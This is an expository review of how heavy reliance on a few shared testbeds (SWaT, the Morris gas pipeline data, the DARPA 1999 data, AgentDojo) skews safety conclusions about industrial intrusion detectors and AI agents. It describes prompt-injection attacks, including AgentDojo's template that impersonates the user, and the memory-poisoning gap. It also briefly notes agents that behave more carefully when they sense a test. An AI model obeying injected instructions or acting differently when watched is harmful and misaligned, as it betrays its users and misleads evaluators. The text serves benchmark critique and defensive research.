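# How dependence on a few shared testbeds distorts safety conclusions about AI agents

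## What a shared testbed is and how safety claims are drawn from it

A testbed is a physical plant, a simulation or a software environment in which people test a system, together with any data recorded from it. Safety and security researchers depend on testbeds because they usually can't experiment on the real system. No operator lets a research group attack a working power station to test its alarms, for example. A testbed or dataset with fixed tasks and a fixed scoring rule is a benchmark, which lets different groups compare their systems. When many groups share the same few testbeds, much of a field's evidence that its methods work comes from those testbeds, so it matters how far their results hold elsewhere.

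Research on detecting attacks against industrial plants works this way, as does the much newer practice of testing whether AI agents can resist manipulation. Here, an AI agent means a language model that acts through tools such as email.

### Industrial control systems and detectors

An industrial control system (ICS) is the set of computers, sensors and actuators that runs a physical process. NIST, the US standards agency, lists manufacturing, production and distribution as examples of such processes. Sensors measure quantities such as pressure or the level in a tank. Small industrial computers called programmable logic controllers read these measurements and send commands to actuators such as pumps and valves. Operators follow the process on a screen and step in when needed.

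Industrial control networks were once isolated. *A Survey on Industrial Control System Testbeds and Datasets for Security Research* (Conti, Donadel and Turrin, 2021) describes how companies have since connected them to their office networks, although many industrial protocols have no encryption or authentication. The attacks it lists that followed include the Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, which destroyed 984 centrifuges in an Iranian uranium-enrichment plant, and a December 2015 attack on a Kyiv power company, which disconnected 30 substations for three hours.

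A detector is a system that raises an alarm when it judges that a plant or network is under attack. It only monitors, so operators can add it to old equipment without modifying anything. *SoK* (Lamberts, Pennekamp and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 609 papers that propose detectors, explains one approach with a water tank. In normal operation, the inlet valve is open only while the water is below its maximum level. Software can extract that rule from a long record of normal running, and an open valve on a full tank then sets off the alarm. Other detectors train on labelled examples of attacks as well as on normal data. They tend to score well, but *A False Sense of Security?* (Kus, Wolsing and colleagues, 2022) points out that such a detector may have learned only the attacks in its training data, even though the main appeal of the whole approach is that it should catch new ones.

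Intrusion detectors need data for training and testing, but real plants seldom provide it, because an attack could damage the process and owners worry about safety, privacy and revealing their weak points. Before shared datasets existed, each group built its own. Morris and Gao, in *Industrial Control System Traffic Data Sets for Intrusion Detection Research*, complained that researchers could not verify one another's results or compare detectors. A common dataset lets them do both. Lin, Verwer and colleagues (2020), in *Using Datasets from Industrial Control Systems for Cyber Security Research and Education*, could compare their detector directly with two published ones because all three had used the same recording.

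### Two plants recorded under attack

That recording came from SWaT (Secure Water Treatment), a small working water plant at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. It produces five gallons of filtered water a minute in six stages: intake, chemical dosing, ultrafiltration, dechlorination, reverse osmosis and storage. In *A Dataset to Support Research in the Design of Secure Water Treatment*, Goh, Adepu and colleagues (2017) ran the plant continuously for eleven days in the winter of 2015–16, seven under normal operation and four with attacks. They logged 51 sensors and actuators once a second, collecting 946,722 samples.

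Goh and colleagues ran 36 attacks, lasting from a few minutes to an hour. The owners' dataset page, iTrust's *Secure Water Treatment (SWaT)*, lists 41 for the same four days. Goh and colleagues intercepted messages on the plant's network and replaced the sensor values on their way to the controllers. In one case they raised the reported level of a tank to 1,100 millimetres for seven minutes. The controller responded as it would to an oversupply and ran a pump to move water to the next stage, while the real level dropped below its low mark. If the attack had continued long enough, it would have emptied the tank and damaged the pumps. Of the 36 attacks, 26 targeted a single point in a single stage, and none was repeated. iTrust has published further recordings, some with attacks, but researchers still usually use the 2015 one.

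The Morris gas pipeline dataset, by contrast, is a record of network traffic from a laboratory pipeline with one pump, one relief valve and one pressure sensor. Turnipseed (2015) recorded it for *A New SCADA Dataset for Intrusion Detection System Research*, a master's thesis supervised by Thomas Morris at Mississippi State University. Each entry is a single message, or packet, labelled as normal or as one of 35 types of attack. The types fall into seven categories. Two consist of false sensor readings, crude in one category and plausible in the other. Three consist of malicious commands, which change the equipment's state, its settings or the behaviour of the network protocol. The other two are denial of service, which floods a device with invalid messages, and reconnaissance, which scans for devices and their functions. Turnipseed ran the attacks many times in random order, with varying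 values, while a script acted as the operator.

The dataset holds 274,628 packets, of which 60,048 (about 22%) belong to attacks. Other sources give different totals. Turnipseed counts one packet fewer, and Lamberts and colleagues report 214,580, which is the number of normal packets alone.

SWaT suits detectors that learn normal behaviour because it includes a week of data without attacks. The gas dataset has no attack-free period set aside for training, but it repeats its attacks, so it suits detectors that learn from examples of attacks.

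### AI agents, prompt injection and AgentDojo

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as email, a browser or a command line, over several steps. To pay a bill, an agent might open the file, find the amount and account number, and then call the bank's payment function. Everything the agent reads reaches the model as text, and language models have no formal means of separating instructions from data. In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by hiding instructions in material the agent will read, such as an incoming email or a web page. The agent may then carry them out with all the access its user has granted.

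Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, built a software testbed for measuring this. It simulates four office-like settings: a workspace with email, calendar and file storage; the messaging service Slack; a travel agency; and a bank. The settings contain 97 user tasks, such as booking a hotel or paying a bill, and 27 attacker goals, such as emailing a security code to a stranger. Each user task is paired with each attacker goal in its setting:

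40 × 6 (workspace) + 21 × 5 (Slack) + 20 × 7 (travel) + 16 × 9 (bank) = 629 security cases.

Ordinary code then compares the simulated inbox, calendar or bank account before and after the run to decide whether the user and the attacker got what they wanted. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a second language model as the judge because an injection that fooled the agent might also fool the judge.

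The 629 cases are somewhat less varied than the number suggests. They cover 27 attacker goals, and the standard test delivers all of them with a single template, a message that addresses the model by name, claims to come from the user and asks for the attacker's task to be done first. Debenedetti and colleagues meant the framework to grow, and *SecOPD* (2026) reports 949 cases in version 1.2.1. The added cases come from extra attacker goals in the workspace. *SecPO*, from October 2026, still includes the standard template, alongside adaptive attacks.

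The version of a testbed matters when comparing scores. The Inspect Evals rewrite of *AgentDojo*, which the UK government maintains, runs the version 1.2.1 tasks through its own agent code. In this rewrite, attacks on OpenAI's GPT-4o succeed in 31.4% of cases, compared with 47.69% on the original leaderboard. For Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the figures are close, at 8.5% and 7.31%.

### What the scores count

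In this invented example, a detector examines 1,000 packets, of which 220 belong to attacks, roughly the share in the gas dataset. The results fit in a small table called a confusion table.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack packets | 198 (true positives) | 22 (false negatives) | 220 |
| Normal packets | 39 (false positives) | 741 (true negatives) | 780 |

Precision is the share of alarms that are correct: 198 / (198 + 39), or 83.5%. Recall is the share of attack packets that set off an alarm: 198 / (198 + 22), or 90%. A detector can push either figure up at the expense of the other, by alarming at everything or at almost nothing, so researchers often report F1, which combines them:

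F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Here it comes to 86.7%. Plain accuracy, the share of all packets classified correctly, is a poor measure when attacks are a minority. The detector in the table reaches 93.9%, but one that never raised an alarm would still reach 78%.

Averages can also hide specific failures. If the 22 missed packets were the data's only examples of one type of attack, the detector would have missed that type entirely and still had a recall of 90%.

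For agents, the main measure is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. It corresponds to the attacks a detector misses, so lower is better. An agent that refuses to do anything has an attack success rate of zero, so AgentDojo also measures utility, the share of the user's legitimate tasks that the agent completes. Debenedetti and colleagues report utility both without attacks and under attack. Under attack, they count a task only if the injection had no side effects. *SecOPD* counts any completed user task, so a single run can be a success for both the user and the attacker.

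A low attack success rate may also mean that the agent is too weak to do what the attacker wants. In the original experiments, more capable models were generally easier to attack, partly because weaker models failed at the malicious tasks as well as the user's. Here too, the overall rate averages over large differences. Against GPT-4o, injections succeeded in 92% of the Slack cases, while one of the travel goals never succeeded.

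### From a score to a claim of safety

All these figures describe results from one testbed with one particular set of attacks. Readers usually want to know something broader, which requires several inferences, each with its own assumption.

To conclude that a system resists other attacks, one must assume that the tested attacks represent future ones. That assumption is hard to justify for SWaT, because Goh and colleagues describe the number of possible attacks as infinite and their own team chose the 36 in the set. The common way of testing on recorded data does little to support it. Researchers split a dataset at random, train on about 80% and test on the rest, so the same types of attack appear in both parts. Kus and colleagues accept this kind of split for tasks such as image classification but reject it for security, where nobody can list every risk in advance and attackers keep changing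 their tools.

Attackers alter their attacks, so it matters whether a test uses static or adaptive ones. A static attack is fixed before anyone has built or seen the defence under test (a defence is any measure added to an agent to resist attacks), while an adaptive attack is revised in response to the defence. One simple defence repeats the user's request after every tool call. Debenedetti and colleagues found that it worked reasonably well against their own template, but doubted that it would withstand an attacker who knew about it, since the injection could tell the model to ignore later instructions. Small changes in wording can affect the result even without an adaptive attacker. When the template addressed GPT-4o by another model's name, the attack's success rate fell from 45.8% to 23.7%. A testbed may also omit whole classes of attack. *Bad Memory* (2026) notes that AgentDojo covers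 attacks within a single session and has no method for testing instructions that an attacker plants in an agent's stored memory to take effect days later.

A claim that a system works in other settings can be strong or weak. The strong claim is that the trained detector would work at another plant without retraining. That is rarely plausible for SWaT, where the rules a detector learns concern particular tanks and pumps. Most researchers make the weaker claim that the same method would work after retraining on data from the new plant. This assumes that the new plant is as regular as the old one and that suitable data exist. If the detector learns from examples of attacks, somebody would first have to attack the new plant, which Lamberts and colleagues count as a drawback of the approach. *ICS-SimLab* (2025) adds that researchers tend to develop a security tool on just one simulation, which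 can bias the tool towards that simulation.

Safety results for agents also depend on the mix of tasks in the testbed. One defence in the AgentDojo experiments has the model choose the tools it needs before it reads any untrusted data, and then withholds the rest. It cut attack success to 7.5%. Much of this reduction came from the mix of tasks, because many users only wanted something read, while the attackers needed to send or change something. The defence offers no protection when the user's task already requires every tool the attacker needs, which was true in 17% of cases. An agent used mainly to send messages and make payments would face such cases far more often.

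Safety in use is the largest claim, and it depends on factors outside the scores, such as how common attacks are. The detector in the table catches 90% of attack packets and raises false alarms on 5% of normal ones. In a plant where one packet in a thousand belongs to an attack, 100,000 packets would include 100 malicious ones. The detector would catch 90 of them and raise 4,995 false alarms. Its recall would be unchanged, but its precision would drop from 83.5% to under 2%, and operators who have to sort through more than 50 false alarms for each real one may well stop looking. Automatic blocking is not an easy alternative, since Lamberts and colleagues warn that it may do more harm in a plant than the suspected attack.

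Plants also change over time. Goh and colleagues assumed that the controllers' software stayed the same during their eleven-day recording, which is a reasonable assumption over that period but less reasonable for equipment that runs for decades.

An attack's success rate per attempt is not the chance that a given victim is compromised, because an attacker can try many times. If every injection had an independent 7.5% chance of success, an attacker who sent ten would have a better than even chance that at least one worked. Real attempts are not independent, so the true figure could be lower or higher. The rate also ignores severity, since a trivial email and a leaked security code each count as one success. In an industrial plant the worst outcomes are more serious, and NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) treats safety as the overarching priority because control software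 acts directly on the physical world. Whether a system is safe enough depends on how much harm its remaining failures would cause, and no benchmark score includes that information.

### Five ways to inflate a claim

Some claims go wrong because a reader infers too much from a sound score, and others because the score itself is too high.

An artefact is a feature of a testbed that affects scores but would be absent or different in real use. The pump in the gas pipeline laboratory could run for only seven minutes at a time and then had to cool for twenty. If a detector scored higher because of this cycle, the cycle would be an artefact. Turnipseed made the dataset to replace an earlier one in which similar accidental patterns revealed the attacks.

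A lenient scoring rule gives credit for performance that would be of little use to an operator. An hour-long attack on SWaT fills 3,600 one-second samples, and a rule might count all of them as detected if the detector raised an alarm during any one. This can be reasonable because one timely alarm may be all an operator needs, but the rule also rewards a detector that raises alarms at random.

An attack set is narrow when it covers a small or unrepresentative part of what attackers could do. The score can then be accurate for those attacks while the safety claim based on it is far too broad.

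Tuning to the test means making design choices based on results from the same cases later used to compute the published score. For example, a researcher may try twenty alarm thresholds on those cases and report the best result. It can also happen across a field without anyone acting improperly, if researchers publish and copy the methods that happen to suit the shared testbed and the others disappear.

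The last way requires a model that can tell it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness. If an agent notices that its inbox is full of invented people and behaves more carefully as a result, its score reflects how it behaves during the test, and it may behave worse in a real inbox.

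## How concentrated the research is, and how it became so

Concentration is the share of a field's studies or decisions that rest on its few most used testbeds. It affects how far one testbed's faults can spread. A flaw in one plant's data misleads a single research group if only that group tests on the plant, but it misleads everybody if all groups do. For industrial control systems, a careful count that ends in 2021 shows a field both concentrated and fragmented. Most researchers used data that nobody else could obtain, and those who used public data mostly used the same two datasets.

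### A count of 609 detector papers

In December 2022 Lamberts and colleagues searched four databases of scientific papers for work whose title, abstract or keywords combined a term such as "industrial control systems" with one such as "intrusion detection". The search returned 3,046 hits, 1,484 of them duplicates. After reading titles and abstracts, they kept 953 papers for full-text review. They could not obtain 13 of these and rejected another 331 that did not fit, for instance because the paper was about ordinary equipment faults, which left 609. One author did all the final screening and extracted the data, which keeps the judgements consistent, though a second reader might have classified some papers differently.

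They also required each paper to use at least one dataset from an industrial system, so the count leaves out anyone who tested an industrial detector only on ordinary computer-network data such as the KDD sets. An earlier review had found that practice to be common.

Only about 203 of the 609 papers (33.3%) used any public dataset. SWaT or the Morris gas data appear in 20.4% of all the papers, or about three fifths of those that used public data. The other public datasets were used far less often.

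| Public dataset | Origin | Type of plant | Share of the 609 papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris gas pipeline | Morris's group | Gas | 11.8% |
| SWaT | iTrust | Water | 9.0% |
| Morris power | Morris's group | Electricity | 5.6% |
| Morris water | Morris's group | Water | 2.8% |
| UCI water | Other | Water | 2.0% |
| BATADAL | iTrust | Water | 1.6% |
| HAI | Other | Several | 1.1% |
| WADI | iTrust | Water | 1.0% |
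| Lemay | Other | Electricity | 1.0% |

Six of these nine come from just two groups, so the field depends even more heavily on a few sources than the shares of individual datasets suggest. If a group records or labels attacks unrealistically, it may do so in everything it publishes. Lamberts and colleagues found 35 public datasets in use, 16 of which appear in only one paper.

Most papers did not try to show that their method works in more than one place. Of the 609 papers, 509 used a single dataset, and the average was 1.3. Even among the other 100, researchers who combined public datasets usually took them from the same source. The most common pair, used in 12 papers, was Morris's gas data and Morris's water data. Only seven papers, just over 1% of the literature, combined public datasets from two different origins. Four of these paired the gas data with the UCI water data, and three paired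 it with SWaT. Broader testing was possible, since two papers used six datasets each.

The public data also represent industry poorly. Modbus, a protocol for exchanging messages with controllers, is one of 11 leading industrial network technologies and has about 10% of the market, according to a market study that Lamberts and colleagues cite. Yet all three network recordings in the table use Modbus. The other six datasets record the physical process and involve no protocol. Detectors for other protocols exist, but their designers mostly tested them on private data. Water and gas plants are also over-represented compared with power generation and manufacturing.

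The popular datasets have also split researchers into two groups. Among the papers with public data, 102 used records of a physical process, 81 used network traffic, and only 19 used both. The two groups rarely cite each other. SWaT and the gas data suit different kinds of detector, so choosing between them largely determines which competitors a researcher's detector is compared with. Lamberts and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of detector are hardly comparable at present.

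### Private data and 186 metrics

About two thirds of the papers used only private data, meaning data that Lamberts and colleagues found no obvious way to obtain. These data may be better than SWaT in some respects, since some could come from working factories or from industries that no public dataset covers. But the papers describe them so unevenly that Lamberts and colleagues did not try to analyse them, and nobody outside the original group can recompute the results. Program code was even rarer, with only 21 of the 609 papers having a clearly visible link to any.

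The scoring was just as scattered, with 186 different metrics across the papers, counting minor variants, and only 12 of those used in ten or more papers. About a quarter of the papers, 157, reported no numbers for detection and described their results in words or graphs. Of the 354 papers that used accuracy, precision, recall or F1, only 82 reported all four.

Recall was the most common metric, appearing in 265 papers, but at least a fifth of these included no metric that depends on how the detector treats normal data. A reader of such a paper could not tell a good detector from one that raised an alarm constantly.

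Two papers can test the same methods on the same dataset, report honest figures and still rank the methods differently because they chose different metrics. Lamberts and colleagues ran ten published detectors, five on each of the two main datasets. The usual metrics gave almost the same ranking on the gas data, but not on SWaT. One neural-network detector missed a single long attack that makes up 63% of the attack samples in SWaT, so its ordinary recall was far below that of its rivals. It was among the best on a version of recall that gives long and short attacks equal weight.

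Because their studies had so little in common, researchers seldom compared their detectors with anyone else's. The average paper included 0.5 comparisons with earlier detectors, although it shared at least one dataset and one metric with 6.0 earlier papers. Comparisons were concentrated in papers that used the popular datasets, which averaged 2.4 for SWaT and 1.7 for the gas data.

Researchers were moving towards public data by the end of the period, and in 2021, 54.7% of the datasets in use were public. Wider use of public data makes results easier to check, but it increases concentration if the newcomers all choose SWaT. The number of papers had been growing by about 41% a year since 2013, so a few more years at that pace could have changed all these shares considerably.

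### Machine learning at large

Researchers have made similar counts for machine learning, where public benchmarks are older and much more established. *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (2021), by Bernard Koch, Emily Denton, Alex Hanna and Jacob Foster, traces how research communities use datasets. AIhub's interview with Koch, *The life of a dataset in machine learning research* (2022), includes the team's plots over time of the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that economists usually apply to incomes. Here the coefficient would be zero if a community used all its datasets equally, and it approaches one as use concentrates on a single dataset.

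Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, report that Koch's group found a few high-profile organisations had introduced a large fraction of the widely used datasets, and that the disparity grew over time. Research on human language was an exception, with more new datasets made for particular tasks. Research communities also borrowed datasets heavily from each other. According to Orr and Kang (2024), in *AI as a Sport*, Koch's group found that over 70% of the benchmark datasets in prominent computer-vision papers had been developed for a different domain. Borrowed data can be good, but they were collected to answer a different question. An industrial example from the table above is the UCI water data, which date from 1993, ten years before the earliest detector paper in the survey.

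Ott and colleagues examined 3,765 image and language benchmarks from Papers With Code, at the time the largest collection of AI benchmark results. Only about half had results from three or more points in time. The most popular 5% of image datasets appeared in as many papers as the other 95% combined. Among language datasets, the top 10% appeared in as many papers as all the rest.

Industrial detection looks fairly normal by comparison. SWaT and the gas data are 2 of 35 public datasets, or about 6%, and appear in about 61% of the papers that used public data. The comparison is rough because the two studies collected their papers differently and a paper may use several datasets. Differences in age also explain some of the inequality. Among datasets whose first results dated from 2018, Ott and colleagues found that it took the top fifth to equal the rest, probably because none had had many years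 to gain users.

Heavy use can make a benchmark less useful. Ott and colleagues traced 1,079 curves of the best score over time and classified 378 as coming close to the highest level early and then hardly moving. They warn that further gains on such benchmarks come increasingly from fitting the benchmark's peculiarities.

Benchmark use is less concentrated among the companies that build the largest models. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) examined the announcements of 139 models that 11 builders released in 2025 and found 231 benchmarks. Of these, 63.2% were used by only one builder, and 38.5% appeared in a single release. A few, such as the science test GPQA Diamond, were widely used. We can learn little about safety from these figures, because the study covered what companies advertise to the public and left out model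 cards, the technical documents in which companies give more detail about safety and security.

### Agent security

Research on attacks against AI agents is much younger, and so far it looks more fragmented than concentrated. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) covers 274 papers, 86 of which concern threats to agents. Those 86 papers used 124 different benchmarks or datasets, 93 of which (75%) appear in only one paper. Of the 31 that more than one paper used, only four were built specifically for agent security: AgentDojo, InjecAgent, AgentHarm and BrowserART. AgentDojo and InjecAgent test prompt injection. AgentHarm measures whether an agent will carry out harmful requests from its own user, and BrowserART tests how easily people can persuade a web-browsing agent to ignore its safety training. The other 27 were general tests of ability or safety tests for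 chatbots.

Although the field used many benchmarks, only four were established tests made for agent security. Researchers working on a particular problem had even fewer options, and anyone with a new defence against prompt injection could hardly avoid AgentDojo or InjecAgent.

The benchmarks also cluster on the same kinds of attack. Shahriar and colleagues identify 25 papers that mainly measure weaknesses instead of introducing an attack. Of these, 14 test attacks through tool responses, 9 test attacks through the user's own request, one tests attacks on an agent's stored memory, and none tests attacks through the messages that agents send each other. A researcher could run several of these benchmarks, get consistent results and still know nothing about attacks through memory or messages between agents. Almost all papers also used OpenAI's GPT models as the underlying model, so papers with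 different testbeds often had a model in common.

Attack success rate, or something like it, is the headline result in 66 of the 86 papers, but the papers define it differently. On WASP, a web-agent benchmark, the rate is as high as 85.7% if it counts agents that start to follow the injected instruction, and 16.7% if it counts attacks that reach their final goal. Shahriar and colleagues also found two studies that both reported an average of 84.30% but had measured different events. Only 19 of the 66 papers also gave a utility figure measured under the same attack. Shahriar and colleagues say that a practitioner who wants to rank two injection defences therefore has to rerun both.

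Such counts have limits. The benchmark figures for agents come from papers about threats, and papers that propose defences may use AgentDojo more often. A benchmark that only one paper has used may have failed to attract users or may just be new. Counting also gives a paper nobody read the same weight as one a company relied on to release a product, and safety decisions may rest on far fewer test suites than the papers do.

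Counting testbeds by name is also an imperfect measure of concentration. SWaT and WADI count as two datasets although they come from one laboratory, and two papers that both list AgentDojo may have run different versions of it. More importantly, a popular testbed is not necessarily misleading. Lamberts and colleagues suspect that quality helps to explain why some public datasets are more popular than others, in which case part of the concentration reflects good judgement. Only experiments can show whether results from SWaT hold elsewhere.

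### Why fields settle on one testbed

Cost is the obvious reason the research is so concentrated. Operators rarely share data, so a research group that wants to test a new detector can either build its own plant to attack or download the SWaT dataset.

The agent papers indirectly support the cost explanation. A simulated inbox is only software, which a student can write, and the 86 agent papers used 124 benchmarks, whereas the 609 industrial papers shared 35 public datasets. But cost can't explain why people who download data choose the same two of those 35. Lamberts and colleagues suggest that the other datasets may be too small, cover only one type of attack, or require knowledge of an obscure protocol, or that people may not have heard of them.

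Much of the remaining concentration comes from habit. Orr and Kang describe how an ordinary dataset becomes a standard. A team picks it because it is convenient. If the team's method succeeds and others cite it, later teams who want to claim an improvement are expected to use the same data. People start to treat frequent use as a sign of quality, even if nobody has examined the dataset closely. Those who publish a better dataset often have to present it alongside the old one, which everybody continues to use.

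Orr and Kang's earliest example is from Bell Labs around 1960, when several American laboratories were trying to make computers read handwriting. Two researchers there, Highleyman and Kamentsky, asked 50 people to write out the alphabet and the ten digits, and scanned the 1,800 characters onto punch cards. Other laboratories asked for copies. In 1963 Highleyman offered to post the cards to anyone who would pay for reproduction and shipping, and called them an "unintended, incomplete, yet interesting, available and temporary standard". Other researchers used them even though he thought a proper standard should be more complete and better thought out.

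Reviewers can make using a standard benchmark compulsory. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, a history of AI research based on interviews, archives and computational analysis, found that a top benchmark score gradually became necessary, though never sufficient, for publication at the main machine-learning venues. This gives researchers good reason to use the standard dataset and to make small improvements to a method that already does well on it.

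This explanation fits industrial detection less well. Papers there compare their detectors with an average of 0.5 earlier ones, so at least half the papers must have made no comparison, and reviewers still accepted them. Researchers who use SWaT made 2.4 comparisons on average, so they may face some pressure to compare. It is equally possible that researchers who already wanted to compare their work chose SWaT because it had published scores, and the survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

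Sometimes a funder imposes a common test. In the 1980s, AI research had a poor reputation after decades of large promises, and speech recognition's was particularly bad. Koch and Peterson quote a 1969 letter in which John Pierce of Bell Labs compared the field's appeal to funders with that of schemes for turning water into gasoline. By 1985 DARPA, the US military's research agency, was interested in speech recognition again but had little money for it. Allen Sears, one of its programme managers, proposed a competition. DARPA would choose the task, every team would transcribe the same previously unseen recordings, and the team with the most words right would win the grant. All teams had to share their methods. This arrangement became known as the Common Task Framework, and *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) attributes its success to DARPA having both the authority and the resources to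 establish it.

The custom spread to fields where no agency was in charge. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) reports that in the late 1980s a graduate student named David Aha set up an online repository at UCI from which anyone could download datasets. Researchers then trained their methods on one part of a dataset and ranked them by their performance on the other.

Koch and Peterson argue that the drawback of this was what they call a monoculture. Benchmarks rewarded predictive accuracy over explanation and efficiency, and very large neural networks turned out to be the best way to get accuracy, so other lines of research shrank. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, a later preprint on the same history, adds that benchmarks and large networks reinforced each other, because the networks are so hard to interpret that a benchmark score became one of the few ways to judge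 them.

Industrial detection has no single dominant method of that kind, but a shortage of suitable datasets narrows the research too. Lamberts and colleagues point out that very few datasets record network traffic and the physical process together. Researchers who design a detector that uses both have few datasets to test it on and no large set of published scores to compare it with. Lamberts and colleagues also know of no dataset that suits both detectors that learn normal behaviour and those that learn from examples of attacks.

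### The case for a shared testbed

History gives strong reasons to think that a field is better off with one imperfect shared test than with none. Before Highleyman's cards, each laboratory measured its handwriting method on its own samples. Bledsoe and Browning had reported that theirs recognised 78.4% of hand-printed characters. Orr and Kang recount that when Highleyman and Kamentsky duplicated the method and ran it on the shared cards, it recognised 19.6%. The cards may have been unusually difficult, but without them nobody could have known how much the original figure depended on the samples. Two thirds of the industrial detector papers up to 2021 likewise reported results from their own data that had not been checked on a shared test.

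The cards also improved testing. When Bledsoe later used them himself, he trained on the characters of 40 writers and tested on the other ten. Orr and Kang think this is probably the first documented split between training and test data, which is now standard practice.

Shared tests can also settle long-running arguments. Speech researchers disagreed about whether to write down the rules of language or to let a statistical model learn from recordings, an approach that linguists had dismissed as "dumb engineering". In 1987, Charles Wayne organised DARPA's first competition, between a rule-based system from Carnegie Mellon University and a statistical one from the company BBN. The statistical system won narrowly, to everyone's surprise. That might have been luck, so the next year DARPA invited five more teams, and the statistical approach won decisively. The measure was crude, because it counted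 correct words and ignored which ones mattered to a sentence's meaning. But Koch and Peterson, who are critical of much that followed, accept that it settled the disagreement after debate had failed to.

Unpopular ideas benefit most from a shared benchmark. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the machine-learning researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson recalls that neural networks carried a stigma before about 2012, and says it took striking results on ImageNet, a benchmark the community understood, to change minds. Without ImageNet, he thinks, the field might have taken many more years to accept neural networks. This counters the charge of monoculture, because the method that now dominates was once unpopular and gained acceptance through a shared benchmark. Wilson also wants future benchmarks to be fresh.

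Shared data also make results easier to check. Anyone who doubts a result on SWaT can download the recording and try to reproduce it, and if the recording has faults, hundreds of users have a chance of noticing them. Outsiders can't do this with a private dataset. Each new group can also start from the last one's published scores instead of rerunning every earlier method, so the work accumulates. This is difficult in agent security while most benchmarks appear in only one paper.

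The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' page for Moritz Hardt's book, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, describes how machine learning broke the rules. Statisticians recommended locking test data in a vault, but machine-learning researchers put theirs on the internet and competed over them for years. This should have ruined the benchmarks, yet they drove the progress of the 2010s. Why they worked is still a research question, which the institute's *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* frames as why benchmarks should produce reliable rankings of models despite such heavy reuse.

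The successes above all came from ranking methods. The DARPA competition showed that one approach to speech was better than another, and ImageNet did the same for images. Safety claims usually need more than a ranking. A plant operator has to know roughly how many attacks a detector will miss, and the better of two detectors may still miss far too many.

Security also lacks two of the conditions that helped DARPA. First, DARPA tested its teams on recordings they had never heard, whereas anyone designing a detector for SWaT can look up all 36 attacks beforehand, including their start and end times. Second, people who talk to a speech recogniser generally want it to understand them, but attackers adapt, so even a ranking that was correct when it was published can go out of date.

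## Errors and artefacts found by auditing testbeds

The most direct way to check a testbed is to examine its data, labels and scoring code without testing any new method. Researchers who study intrusion detection on ordinary computer networks have the longest record of such audits, because they have shared data since 1998.

### A simulated air force base

In 1998 and 1999, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory compared intrusion detectors for DARPA. The laboratory could not publish real traffic for privacy reasons, so it built a small network that imitated an air force base, used software to generate its users' everyday traffic, and ran attacks against it. In 1999, eight organisations entered 18 systems. The organisations received three weeks of traffic for development and then searched two more weeks for 201 attacks. The four best systems detected 40% to 55% of the attacks they were designed to detect,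 with at most ten false alarms a day. The laboratory released the recorded traffic, which became the largest public benchmark in the field.

McHugh, in *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* (2000), reviewed everything the laboratory had published about the work, mainly about the 1998 round. The evaluation weighed detections against false alarms, which ordinary traffic triggers, so the simulated traffic had to trigger about as many false alarms as real traffic would. McHugh found no sign that anyone had checked whether it did. Real networks carry a good deal of malformed and odd-looking data, but the simulation apparently had none. The simulated traffic was also very light. McHugh calculated average rates of 9 to 51 kilobits a second on four sample days, while a university building with about 100 workstations averaged 500.

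The attacks were also unrepresentative. Scans are by far the most common hostile activity on real networks, but the laboratory included fewer scans than attempts by ordinary users to gain administrator rights. In the test phase, 85 attacks targeted three machines, so a team could have reduced its false alarms by ignoring the rest of the network. McHugh did not accuse any team of doing this, and he said that the flaws he found might or might not matter.

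Mell, Hu and colleagues, three of whom worked at Lincoln Laboratory, acknowledged in *An Overview of Issues in Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* that the field had no comprehensive and rigorous way to test a detector.

### How one byte found 79 attacks

Mahoney and Chan (2003) showed in *An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data* that artefacts in the data did matter. They wrote a detector that, in their words, "could not possibly work". It examines only one byte, a number from 0 to 255, in the first packet of each incoming connection. It records the values this byte takes during a week without attacks, then raises an alarm whenever a new value appears.

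This detector found 79 of the 177 attacks visible in the traffic (45%), with 43 false alarms, when it was set to read the third byte of the sender's internet address. That would have put it among the best systems of 1999. A lucky choice of byte can't explain the result, since the detector found at least 64 attacks with each of the address's four bytes.

The method worked because few outside addresses connected to the simulated base. In the attack-free weeks there were only 29, and half of these appeared in the first 0.1% of the traffic. The attackers used other addresses, so a new address usually meant an attack. A real web server receives connections from new addresses all day. Mahoney and Chan's own department server, for example, received connections from 24,924 addresses, and 53% of them appeared only in the second half of the recording.

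They then mixed the department's traffic into the training and test weeks, as though the server belonged to the base, and left the attacks unchanged. The same detector raised no alarms, because the training traffic already contained every value of the third byte that appeared in the test.

Another artefact came from a counter called "time to live", which each router on a packet's route reduces by one. Lincoln Laboratory had generated attacks and normal traffic on different machines, and many attack packets arrived with a counter one lower than usual. A detector that used only this counter found 24 attacks with 4 false alarms, but on the mixed traffic it found 5 attacks with 43 false alarms.

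More serious detectors had also benefited from the artefact. LERAD, one of Mahoney and Chan's own detectors, learns rules about many features of a connection. It found 87 attacks in the original data and 30 in the mixed data. They judged a detection legitimate if the feature that revealed the attack was related to it, a test they call somewhat subjective. By that test, 49 of the 87 detections were legitimate, and 25 of the 30. LERAD had some real ability, but its original score overstated it. The number of legitimate detections also roughly halved, so the added traffic removed the artefact but also made the task harder in general.

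The SPADE detector allows a cleaner comparison, although the numbers are small. When it used source addresses, it detected six attacks before Mahoney and Chan mixed real traffic into the test data and one or two afterwards. Without source addresses, it detected eight before and seven to nine afterwards. They could test only the features present in their real traffic. That traffic included no sessions of telnet, an old remote-login service, so they could not check telnet for artefacts.

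### KDD Cup 99, NSL-KDD and CICIDS2017

Many machine-learning researchers know the DARPA data as a table with one row per connection, which the organisers of a 1999 competition, the KDD Cup, made from the 1998 recording. According to the data-mining newsletter KDnuggets (2007), people kept using both versions after McHugh's critique because they had nothing better.

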